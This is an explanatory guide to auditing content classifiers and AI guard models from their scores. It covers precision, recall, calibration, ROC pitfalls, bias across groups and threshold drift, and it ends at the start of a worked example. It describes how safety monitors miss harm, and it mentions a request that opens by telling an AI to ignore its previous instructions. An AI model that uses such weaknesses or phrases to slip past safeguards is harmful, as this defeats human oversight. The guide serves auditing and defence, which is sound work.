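# How to infer a content classifier's behaviour from its scores and find the harmful cases it misses

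## What does a classifier's score tell you, and what does it leave out?

A content classifier is a program that gives a piece of text or an image a numerical score for how likely it is to be harmful. Social media companies run classifiers on new posts to decide what to remove, hide or pass to a human moderator. Developers of AI products run them on what users type and what the model writes back. The people whose posts are scored, and often the people who use the classifier, cannot inspect its training data or inner workings, because the company that built it keeps them private. But they can submit items and read the scores, which is enough to learn a good deal about what the classifier responds to and, with more work, to find harmful items it misses and estimate how many there are.

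OpenAI's free moderation service for text and images is a typical example. For every item, it returns an overall yes-or-no flag, a flag for each of 13 categories (hate, harassment, self-harm, violence and so on), and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, where a higher number means more confidence that the item belongs there. It does not return the threshold, which is the lowest score that triggers a flag. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer wonders whether to allow an image that is flagged but scores under 50%, and another post asks OpenAI to publish the threshold along with the scores. Someone with enough flags and scores for one category can narrow down the threshold if it is fixed, because it must be above the highest unflagged score and at or below the lowest flagged one. Several categories, including hate, cover only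 text, so an image sent without text scores 0 in all of them whatever it shows.

The effect of a threshold is easiest to see on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bluesky sends images to Hive AI, a commercial classifier that returns scores for about a hundred visual categories, and then applies fixed rules to turn some of those scores into labels. An image gets the self-harm label if its self-harm score is 0.96 or more, so a score of 0.95 isn't enough. An image that scores 0.89 for sexual activity is treated the same as one that scores 0.10. The rules come from code that Bluesky published in 2024 and may have changed since, but they flagged 311 of the 336 labelled posts that Singh and colleagues ran through them. Somebody chooses the threshold after the scores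 exist, and moving it doesn't change them, which is a central point of *Evaluating a classifier*, a teaching page from the Swiss university EPFL.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose a messaging service runs 1,000,000 messages through a classifier, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The classifier flags 1,400 messages, of which 700 are harmful. Every message falls into one of four groups.

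| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 true positives (TP) | 700 false positives (FP) | 1,400 |
| Unflagged | 300 missed cases, or false negatives (FN) | 998,300 true negatives (TN) | 998,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

An investigator who has only the messages, scores and flags can fill in just the right-hand column of this table. To fill in the rest, people have to read messages and judge them. Once the four counts are known or estimated, the investigator can calculate the usual measures.

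| Measure | What it gives | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that are harmful | (TP + FN) / all | 0.1% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 50% |
| Recall | share of harmful items that are flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 70% |
| False negative rate | share of harmful items that are missed | FN / (TP + FN) | 30% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless items that are flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | about 0.07% |
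| Elusion | share of unflagged items that are harmful | FN / (FN + TN) | about 0.03% |

The false positive rate and the precision both reflect the same 700 mistakes, but the false positive rate looks excellent while the precision looks mediocre. This is because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a very small fraction of them produces as many false alarms as correct detections.

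Elusion, the least familiar of these measures, comes from legal document review. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines it as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population. When harm is rare, a low elusion is only weak evidence that a classifier works well. If the classifier in the example flagged nothing, elusion would equal the prevalence of 0.1%, and using the classifier only lowers it to 0.03%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) uses "false negative rate" for the share of violating posts among those still visible, which is elusion. In the example, elusion is a thousand times smaller than the false negative rate in its usual sense, so a reader who sees a "false negative rate of 0.03%" should check the denominator.

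### Accuracy when harm is rare

Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right, (TP + TN) / all. In the example, it is (700 + 998,300) / 1,000,000, or 99.9%. A filter that flags nothing would also have an accuracy of 99.9%, because it would get all 999,000 harmless messages right while missing all 1,000 harmful ones.

The two accuracies are exactly equal because, compared with flagging nothing, a classifier gains one correct answer for every true positive and loses one for every false positive. The difference in accuracy is therefore (TP − FP) / all, which is zero when there are 700 of each. With one more false positive, the classifier would be less accurate than a filter that flags nothing, although it would still catch 700 harmful messages. Whenever precision is below 50%, flagging nothing gives higher accuracy than using the classifier.

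The same thing happens with real data. In a test on news comments, a keyword filter that Wei and colleagues built had an accuracy of nearly 95% but a recall of 33%. About 5.9% of the comments were toxic, so a filter that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, and since 1 July 2025 they do so on common templates, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read "accuracy" as precision and recall, reported separately. That seems right, because a company could otherwise meet the literal wording by reporting high accuracy for a filter that misses most harmful content.

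### Ordering, deciding and stating a probability

A score can be good for three different things, and evidence that it is good for one of them says little about the others.

The first use of a score is to rank items, with harmful ones above harmless ones. A common measure of this is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A related measure, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), summarises how precision changes as the threshold drops and recall rises. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives AUPRC for each category on text, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The ranking therefore seems much more dependable in some categories than in others, although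 AUPRC also depends on how common each kind of harm was in the test set. These figures don't measure the share of harmful items the service flags in use.

That depends on the second thing, deciding, which the threshold controls. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it the same, and usually reduces precision. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), a system called Laya had a precision of 72.3% and a recall of 6.1% on HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech. Most of its flags were correct, but it missed about 94% of the posts it should have flagged. Those two numbers alone don't show whether Laya orders posts badly or orders them well but has too high a threshold, which is why the benchmark measures AUROC separately.

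The third is stating a probability. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm only if about 80% of the items that score 0.8 are harmful. Researchers call this property calibration. To assess stated probabilities, the benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless).

Neither good ranking nor good calibration guarantees the other. Squaring all of a classifier's scores keeps the items in the same order, and squaring the threshold too keeps every decision the same. But an item that scored 0.8 now scores 0.64, and the two numbers cannot both be the right probability. A classifier that gives each of the million messages in the example a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, since 0.1% of them are harmful, but its scores are no help in finding the harmful ones.

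It is often unclear whether a published score is meant as a probability. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes earlier OpenAI documentation as warning that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's current guide no longer has that sentence and refers to the model's confidence, but it advises developers that rules built on the scores may need recalibration when the underlying model changes. Until someone has checked, it is safest to assume only that the scores put messages in the right order. If they were true probabilities, an investigator could add up the scores of the unflagged messages to get the expected number of misses. In the example, an average score of 0.0003 would give the right answer, about 300. An average of 0.001, a difference too small to matter for most purposes, would give about 1,000.

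### Who settles what counts as harmful

The formulas above all treat each message as either harmful or not. In practice, human readers decide which it is by applying a written policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted the words in the moderation policies of four platforms and found 3,014 for Bluesky and 26,298 for Meta, with X and TikTok in between. When they gave AI models only the short label descriptions from Bluesky's policy, the models flagged far more posts than the human readers did. With the detailed rules added, the models flagged roughly half as many of the same posts.

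An investigator who uses the wrong policy will mistake correct scores for misses. OpenAI's definition of hate covers attacks on grounds such as race, religion or disability. Hateful content about other groups counts as harassment, and OpenAI gives chess players as an example, so a low hate score on a vicious message about chess players is not an error. Another classifier, Perspective, scores toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Many comments that meet this definition fit none of OpenAI's categories.

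Human labels can also be disputed. Singh and colleagues had two people judge 2,000 Bluesky posts as safe or unsafe. The two disagreed on 173 posts, and a third person decided those. The readers judged only 51% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled "rude" to be unsafe. Missing context may explain some of that gap, because nearly all of these posts were replies and the readers saw them without the conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have had. Measured precision is therefore how often a classifier's flags match the judgments of particular readers, given the information they had.

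The larger difficulty is that unflagged items normally have no labels. Flagged items leave some evidence, because moderators review them and users appeal. Max Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* shows the limits of that evidence using Meta's figures for adult nudity in late 2024. Removals and other actions roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million, while the number of appeals stayed level but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta was therefore probably acting wrongly against more posts than before, but nobody can compute its precision from these figures, because many people never appeal. There is even less evidence about missed cases, since no author appeals because a harmful post stayed up, and unless someone reports the post, nothing distinguishes it from other unflagged items. Davy compares the problem to the "dark figure" of unreported crime, with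 the difference that a platform holds all the posts and could sample them at any time.

Singh and colleagues did that sampling from outside. Their readers reviewed 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 27 unsafe. Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27, a recall of 22%. With so few cases, the true figure could well be half that or nearly double. The figure also covers the whole moderation service, not only the image classifier. The service had caught 6 of the 10 posts with the kinds of harm that Bluesky labels automatically, and none of the other 17, for which it relies on human moderators.

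### Two tasks that need different samples

Someone who has only a classifier's inputs and scores has two tasks. The first is to work out which features of a message raise or lower its score. The second is to find examples of harmful messages the classifier misses, then estimate how many there are. Both tasks require choosing which messages to read, and a selection that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

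Singh and colleagues' sampling makes their precision figure somewhat too low for Bluesky's labels overall. They drew about 111 posts from each of nine labels, which is sensible for learning how each label works, and found 83.7% of the 1,000 posts unsafe. But Bluesky applies some labels much more often than others. Pornography accounts for around 70% of these labels, and the readers agreed with every pornography label they checked. Weighting each label by its frequency raises the overall precision to roughly 95%.

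The gap is far wider for misses. Majumdar and colleagues picked 1,000 unlabelled posts that resembled posts Bluesky had labelled, and their readers judged 34.6% of them unsafe, against 2.7% in a random sample of posts. The first sample is very useful for finding examples of missed harm, since reading a thousand posts turns up 346. But it would greatly overestimate elusion. For the invented classifier, a rate of 34.6% would imply about 345,000 missed cases among the unflagged messages, when there are 300. A random sample of the unflagged messages avoids this bias, but a thousand of them would contain 0.3 missed cases on average, and about three times in four the reader would find none.

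## What does the distribution of scores reveal?

Plotting the scores takes very little effort, so it is sensible to do it before reading any messages. A plot shows where most messages score, how finely the classifier grades them, and whether some groups of messages score higher than others. Most shapes have more than one explanation, though, and you usually need labels to choose between them.

### How to plot the scores

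The simplest plot is a histogram, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and draws a bar for the number of messages in each. When harm is rare, the bars for flagged messages are hard to see on an ordinary histogram. In the example, if a bar for all the unflagged messages were a metre high, a bar for all the flagged ones would be 1.4 millimetres high. A logarithmic scale for the counts, on which each step up means ten times as many messages, makes both bars visible.

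The scores often need rescaling too, because 0.99 and 0.9999 land in the same bin even though, read as probabilities, they mean a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the message is harmless. Converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), spreads such scores out without changing the order of the messages. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2, while 0.01 becomes −4.6. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log-odds, so the investigator has to count them separately. If a service rounds its scores to two decimals, everything from 0.995 up becomes 1, and rescaling can't recover the differences.

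When some messages have labels, it helps to draw separate curves for harmful and harmless messages, each scaled to its own total. Otherwise the 1,000 harmful messages are too few to see beside the 999,000 harmless ones. Where the two curves overlap, any threshold will produce misses, false positives or both. Without labels, an investigator can still draw separate curves for groups identifiable from the messages themselves, such as by language, length or whether they contain a certain word. The investigator should also be able to get easily from any part of a plot to the messages behind it. *Prediction Scores as a Window into Classifier Behavior* (2017) presents Classilist, an interactive tool that links scores to the items, their features and whether the classifier was right.

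### What the shapes can mean

**Two separated humps** can mean that the classifier scores harmless messages low and harmful ones high, but they can also separate short messages from long ones, or one language from another. When harm is rare, the size of the upper hump can rule out the first explanation. If that hump held 5% of the messages in the example, or 50,000, at most 1,000 of them could be harmful, so at least 98% of the hump would be harmless. The humps may also come from how the collection was put together, because a classifier that would show one hump on ordinary traffic can show two on a test set that is half harmful. Plotting each language, length or source separately is a quick check. If each group has a single hump in a different place, the differences between groups probably explain the two humps.

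When harm is rare, a working classifier should produce **a long tail** towards high scores, with nearly all other scores close to 0. But the tail may consist largely of harmless messages that have something in common, such as news reports about violence. In the example, half the messages above the threshold are harmless.

**Ties**, where many messages have exactly the same score, suggest that the classifier grades coarsely. But the messages may be copies of one another, as with spam, or the score may be a default, like the 0 that OpenAI's service gives an image in a text-only category. Removing duplicates and defaults shows whether they account for all the ties.

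Coarse scores are a problem because no threshold can separate messages with the same score. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared two scores from QwQ-32B, a language model asked to judge texts as safe or unsafe: the probability it assigned to the answer "unsafe", and a confidence from 0 to 100 that it stated. The two scores ranked texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Yet when the researchers set thresholds that flagged at most 1% of safe texts, the probability caught 30.6% of unsafe texts on average and the stated confidence caught 10.0%. On five of the nine test sets, the stated confidence caught none. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to its small number of distinct values. If 3% of safe texts share the highest stated confidence, any threshold that flags anything flags at least 3% of safe texts, so the only way to stay within the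 1% limit is to flag nothing.

**Scores concentrated at 0 and 1** suggest overconfidence, or a service that turns a yes-or-no verdict into a number. Rounding can also produce this pattern, as can a classifier that is always right or a collection in which every message is easy. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs labelled messages to measure how well the scores match the frequency of harm and how much harm the classifier catches at a low false-alarm rate.

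### Comparing scores with frequencies

A reliability diagram shows how well a classifier is calibrated across its range of scores. The investigator sorts labelled messages by score into bins, usually of equal width, and plots one point per bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful messages on the vertical axis. If the classifier is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high.

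The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number. It is the average distance between score and frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the messages:

ECE = Σ (messages in bin / all messages) × |share harmful in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose the classifier in the example has a threshold of 0.5, and that flagged messages score 0.9 on average and unflagged ones score 0.001. These two bins are enough to show the calculation.

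| Bin | Messages | Average score | Share harmful | Gap | Gap × share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 998,600 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.00070 |
| 0.5 and above | 1,400 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.00056 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | | | 0.00126 |

The overall ECE is only about 0.13%, even though the flagged messages have an average score of 0.9 and only half of them are harmful. For the flagged messages alone, the ECE would be 40%, but they hardly affect the overall figure because they make up 0.14% of the messages. When harm is rare, the overall ECE is therefore a poor measure of error in the scores that matter most, and it is better to look at the diagram or calculate the error separately for high scores.

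Studies of AI safety classifiers often use a slightly different version, which compares the classifier's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. A score of 0.02 then counts as 98% confidence that the item is harmless. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this version to test nine guard models, which are language models trained to check users' prompts to an AI system and its responses. The test sets contained far more harm than ordinary traffic does, so the rare-harm problem above did not make the results look better than they were. The lowest average error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Several of the models, including Llama-Guard and WildGuard, were more than 90% confident in most of their verdicts.

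Calibration error also varied a great deal between test sets, so a figure from one set is weak evidence about another. WildGuard, which had the lowest average ECE for prompts, had an ECE of 4.4% on one set and 33.8% on another. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around an AI system's safety rules), its verdicts were very good by the usual measure, but its ECE was 34.9%.

A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds value by the same number. With a temperature of 2, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.91. Scaling doesn't change the order of the items or, at a threshold of 0.5, the decisions. When Liu and colleagues chose temperatures using one test set and applied them to the others, WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and the best response model's error rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They left out commercial moderation services because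 their scores cannot simply be read as probabilities. An outside investigator can still draw a reliability diagram for such a service, but has to supply the labels.

### Why a high AUROC can go with poor recall

The ROC curve shows the recall a classifier achieves at every false positive rate from 0% to 100%. The AUROC is the area under this curve, which equals the average recall over that range. Almost none of the range is usable when harm is rare. For the messaging service, a false positive rate of 1% would mean 9,990 false positives and at most 1,000 true positives, so precision could not exceed about 9%. At 0.1%, there would be 999 false positives.

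False positive rates from 0 to 1% take up only a hundredth of the ROC curve's width, so a classifier could have zero recall across that range and still have an AUROC of 0.99. This would happen if 1% of harmless messages scored above every harmful one and the rest scored below. Suppose a second classifier scores 70% of harmful messages above every harmless one and scatters the other 30% at random among the harmless messages. Its AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, but its recall at a 0.1% false positive rate is about 70%. The messaging service should prefer the second classifier, even though its AUROC is much lower.

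For this reason, researchers who work with rare events report recall at a fixed, low false positive rate, and plot the ROC curve with a logarithmic false positive axis so that the low rates are readable. Chegini and colleagues drew such a plot for Lynx, a model that checks whether an AI system's answer agrees with its source documents. Letting Lynx reason in writing before its verdict generally raised the AUROC, but at false positive rates below 1%, Lynx had higher recall without the reasoning.

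Measuring recall at a false positive rate as low as 0.1% takes many harmless examples. In a test set with 250 of them, a single false positive is a rate of 0.4%, so the set can't be used to measure recall at 0.1%. Even with 1,000, the result depends on the one or two highest-scoring harmless messages.

### What happens when scores saturate

When nearly all of a classifier's scores are close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold changes few verdicts. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) gives an extreme example. It compares two guards that check AI responses, with or without images. One is an existing reasoning guard, which writes out an argument before giving its verdict, and the other is Na's own label-only guard, ResponseGuard, which produces a score directly. They had similar F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, at 76.6 for the reasoning guard and 77.3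 for ResponseGuard. But the reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when Na limited false positives to 1%.

ResponseGuard's scores were spread out, and their expected calibration error was 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after temperature scaling. Scores like these help in deciding which cases to send to a human. When Na set aside the least confident half of the cases, ResponseGuard's error rate on the rest was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on all cases. Despite the good calibration, 0.5 was not a good threshold. When the guard rechecked each answer after every sentence and stopped it at a score of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers.

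Na tested only one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, and the two guards differ in their underlying models and training objectives as well as in whether they reason. Chegini and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by testing the same fine-tuned safety classifier with and without reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, its recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning improved accuracy, but at the default threshold of 0.5 the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of safe texts to reach a recall of 76.9%. Tightening the threshold until it flagged only 1% of safe texts therefore cut its recall by more than four-fifths, slightly less than the loss Na found.

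To find out why, the researchers interrupted language models at successive points in their reasoning and recorded the score each time. For one safe message, the score for "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average score across many false positives rose in the same way. Harmless messages that the model misjudged ended up with scores as high as those of harmful ones, so raising the threshold removed correct flags along with the false ones.

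Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. On CovidQA, where the task was to spot answers about Covid-19 that the source text did not support, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, its false positive rate was only 2.4% even at the default threshold, so there were few confident mistakes to reduce recall. Reasoning also isn't the only cause of extreme scores. Several of the guards that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 were overconfident even though they gave their verdicts directly. The low calibration error that Na reports is therefore best seen as a property of ResponseGuard on those benchmarks, and an investigator should not assume that every label-only guard shares it.

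Saturation also makes missed harm harder to find. When scores are graded, an investigator can start with the messages just below the threshold. If nearly every unflagged message scores 0, almost all the harmful messages the classifier missed also score 0, and the investigator can't use the scores to decide which messages to read first.

### Comparing the scores of different groups

A classifier can rank messages well within every group and still score one group much more harshly than another. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that early versions of a classifier trained on Wikipedia discussions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of all comments, and the classifier had learned to associate the word itself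 with toxicity.

Measuring AUROC separately for each group can miss differences in scores between groups. In one simulation, comments contained the word "tall", "average" or "short", and the classifier gave both toxic and harmless "short" comments much higher scores. The AUROC within each group was 0.93, because toxic comments still usually scored above harmless ones from the same group. It dropped to 0.79 for all the comments together, because many harmless "short" comments outscored toxic comments from the other groups. A single threshold would therefore work badly, even though the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments well within each group.

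The researchers first proposed pinned AUC, which mixes comments from one group with an equal number drawn from the whole collection. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) later showed that this measure can hide bias when groups contain different proportions of toxic comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with three measures. Each is an ordinary AUROC, but takes its harmful and harmless items from a different combination of the group and the "background", which means everything outside the group.

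| Measure | Harmful items | Harmless items | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | from the group | from the group | Poor ranking within the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | from the background | from the group | Likely false positives in the group |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | from the group | from the background | Likely missed cases in the group |

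Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier, using short sentences built from templates. For sentences containing "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word was more likely than not to outscore a toxic sentence without it. For "gay", the BPSN AUC was 0.57. In a later version, which Perspective's developers had trained with extra harmless examples, the two BPSN AUCs rose to 0.91 and 0.84. The BNSP AUC was at least 0.94 for every term they listed, so the classifier rarely scored toxic sentences containing a term below harmless sentences without it.

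The shift was still visible in a fourth measure, the negative average equality gap, which compares harmless items in a group with harmless items outside it and is 0 if neither tends to score higher. For "gay" it was 0.48 in the first version and 0.47 in the later one, close to the maximum of 0.5. Harmless sentences with the word still outscored about 97% of other harmless sentences, but they outscored fewer toxic ones than before. The remaining shift might not matter to a site that removes only the highest-scoring comments, but a site that reviews comments in order of score would still treat these sentences differently.

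Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million online comments with toxicity labels, 450,000 of which also had labels for the identities they mentioned. The measures were generally lower on these real comments than on template sentences, and they varied more between groups. The later version of the classifier did better on short comments, which the extra training data had targeted, but its results changed little over comments of all lengths.

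All of these measures need labels, and the same data show why. Raters judged 28% of the comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people to be toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so even an unbiased classifier would give the comments mentioning them higher scores on average. An investigator who sees only that scores are higher for one group cannot tell whether the classifier is biased against that group or people attack it more often. Comparing only messages labelled harmless removes that ambiguity. Without labels, the investigator can still change a single word in a message and see how the score changes, an approach described in "How can a guess about the classifier be tested?"

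### When a model update moves the scores

A threshold that worked before an update can fail after it, even if the classifier still ranks messages as well. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a newer release without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 cases (16 updates, two of them tested on two datasets), the false positive rate at least doubled in 10 and at least halved in one.

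The worst case was an update from a base version of the Mistral-7B model to one trained to follow instructions. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC barely moved, from 0.917 to 0.911. A similar rise would turn the messaging service's 700 false positives into about 10,500. Recall also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, because harmful prompts scored higher too. Another Mistral update had the opposite effect. Recall at the unchanged threshold fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so someone monitoring the AUROC alone would have missed both changes.

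Small shifts in the harmless scores have large effects on the false positive rate because a strict threshold lies far out in the tail of those scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean then rises by half a standard deviation, 3.4% of harmless messages score above the threshold. If the spread also increases by a fifth, 6.4% do. Shire and Kim found that changes in mean and spread accounted for most of the change they saw in the false positive rate. In a set of 63 comparisons, a model based on these two numbers came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change 90.5% of the time. On the 22 comparisons where the rate had clearly moved, it did so 77.3% of the time.

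A fairly simple remedy is to rescore stored harmless prompts and use the new scores to reset the threshold. When Shire and Kim did this, the false positive rate returned to within a few per cent of its target in all nine cases they tried. The reset doesn't guarantee the old recall. In the worst case described above, recall was 35.1% after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update.

Commercial classifiers differ from these probes, and their thresholds may drift by different amounts. But an outside investigator can still use this method by keeping a fixed set of messages and rescoring it from time to time. The histogram of new messages can shift because the classifier changed or because people are writing different things, and the histogram alone doesn't show which. If the scores of the fixed messages change, the classifier has changed. If they stay the same while the histogram shifts,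 people are probably writing different things.

### The same histogram can hide very different error rates

Suppose two services each run a million messages through a classifier and get exactly the same scores. Each flags 1,400 messages, 700 of which are harmful, but the first service misses 300 harmful messages and the second misses 3,000. Recall is therefore 70% at the first service and 19% at the second, even though every histogram and log-odds plot of the unlabelled scores is the same for both.

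More detailed plots of the scores do not help, because error rates also depend on which messages were actually harmful. If the scores were calibrated, adding up those of the unflagged messages would give the expected number of misses, but checking calibration also requires labels. To find out whether recall is nearer 70% or 19%, people have to read and label messages from different score bands, including the lowest.

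## How do you read ranked outputs and errors to form a hypothesis?

A first reading of messages from across the score range takes about an hour. Unlike plots, it lets an investigator judge which messages are harmful and guess why the classifier scored them as it did.

### A reading procedure

1. Sort the messages by score and remove near-copies, so that one spam message sent fifty times doesn't fill the top of the list.
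2. Take the 20 highest-scoring messages, the 20 lowest, and the 20 nearest the threshold on each side.
3. Add ten random messages from each of ten score bands (ranges of scores). Bands of equal width in log-odds work better than equal slices from 0 to 1, because the lowest slice would contain nearly everything.
4. Shuffle the 180 messages and hide their scores, flags and any existing labels.
5. Judge each message against the written policy as harmful, harmless or unclear, and note the rule and the words that settled it.
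6. Reveal the scores and list every message where the judgment and the flag disagree.
7. Read those messages again beside similar ones that the classifier got right.

The scores need to stay hidden until step 6 because a reader who sees 0.97 next to an ambiguous message has a reason to look for harm in it, and may then take that interpretation as proof that the score was right. Shuffling matters for the same reason, since a message's position in a sorted list reveals roughly what it scored. The 180 messages are for forming hypotheses, and the share of them that is harmful can't be used to estimate the share in the whole million.

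### What each part of the range can teach

The top-ranked examples show what is enough to produce a high score, which may not be harm. ParityBOT was a bot that responded to abuse of women in politics on Twitter. In *#ContextMatters* (2021), people read 355 tweets that it had scored above 0.9 for toxicity and judged only 52% of them toxic. The section "Why can the highest-scoring examples mislead?" explains other problems with top-ranked examples.

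The lowest-scoring messages show what keeps a score down. A harmful message among them is a confident miss, meaning it scores far below the threshold. Few readers will find one this way, because only about 3 in 10,000 unflagged messages in the example are harmful. Most of the missed cases readers find at this stage will be near misses, which score just below the threshold, or will come from user reports or an already labelled collection.

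Messages just above and just below the threshold have almost the same score but may have nothing else in common. The most useful are pairs with similar wording that fall on opposite sides, because the few words that differ may explain why the classifier flagged one and not the other.

False positives point to cues that the classifier overweights. A classifier in *ToxCCIn* (2021) flagged a harmless comment in which it rated "brown" the most toxic word. It also reacted to a word fragment common in insults such as "ignorant" and "arrogant". *GLiGuard* (2026) lists similar errors by a small guard model of the same name, which flagged a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime. The model also flagged a request for marketing help that began by telling the AI system to ignore its previous instructions, a common opening in jailbreaks.

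Missed cases point to cues that the classifier does not use. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) sorted 100 of them by cause, attributing 65 to misspellings, 25 to implicit racism, ageism or sexism, and 5 to context. The other 5 were harmless messages that annotators had labelled toxic because of swearing. In news-site comments, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that missed cases tended to be indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context, while false positives tended to be political or emotional comments that harassed nobody.

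Sometimes a classifier misses harm because the underlying model can't follow the text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to detect story continuations in which someone gets injured. In one missed case, priests aimed deadly spells at a character and the continuation said only that they "were successful". Smaller language models continued the passage as if nothing bad had happened to him, which suggests they hadn't understood it. In another missed case, a character fired a gun at a man and the continuation said that the shot had the expected effect. The language model that wrote this continuation seemed to understand that someone was hurt, so poor comprehension was a less likely explanation.

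A pattern among errors means little until you have checked for it among correct decisions. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a human check of 5,000 conversations between software developers that a language model had classified and a second automatic check had passed. The human check found four toxic conversations that the model had called non-toxic. Three involved a disagreement over a bug report or proposed change that had been closed without being resolved. This pattern is a reasonable lead, but four cases are very few, and many of the toxic conversations that the model caught may have ended the same way.

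### Four kinds of error

Sorting the disagreements by probable cause helps because each cause needs a different response. All the examples in this table come from *GLiGuard*.

| Kind | How to recognise it | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Fresh readers reject the existing label | "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", labelled safe | Correct the label |
| Unclear policy | Careful readers interpret the same rule differently | Personal accounts of an injury or past self-harm | Get a ruling |
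| Missing context | The judgment changes when the reader sees the rest of the conversation | "Yes, that is the one.", labelled unsafe because of the conversation around it | Find out what the classifier receives |
| Wrong cue | The message and the policy are both clear, but the score is wrong | The newsletter question | Form a hypothesis about the cue |

The rows are listed in a sensible order for checking. Almost any error can be blamed on some cue, so an investigator who starts by looking for cues will invent explanations for scores that were right. To check for missing context, the investigator judges each message first on its own and then with the conversation around it. A classifier that receives only single messages can't be expected to catch harm that is apparent only from the conversation.

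Two of these problems, missing context and inconsistent labels, are long-standing. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (2018), van Aken, Risch and colleagues analysed the errors of a combination of several classifiers and named both among the open challenges.

How finely an investigator can sort errors depends on what the system reveals. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) tested a system that summarises how a GitHub discussion is going, then predicts whether it will turn toxic. Two researchers sorted all 30 of its errors. Of the 22 missed cases, 10 involved subtle signs, such as frustration, that the system overlooked or underestimated. In another 3, the summary was accurate but the prediction was wrong. Someone who saw only the scores could not have told these two groups apart. Labelling an error "wrong cue" is therefore a guess about how the classifier works until somebody tests it. When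 there are hundreds of errors, software can do a first grouping (see "Can software propose the hypotheses?").

### A worked example

Suppose the messaging service's policy bans messages that insult or exclude a person, and the threshold is 0.5. The investigator has eight messages with labels from an earlier review and judges each one again without seeing its score or label.

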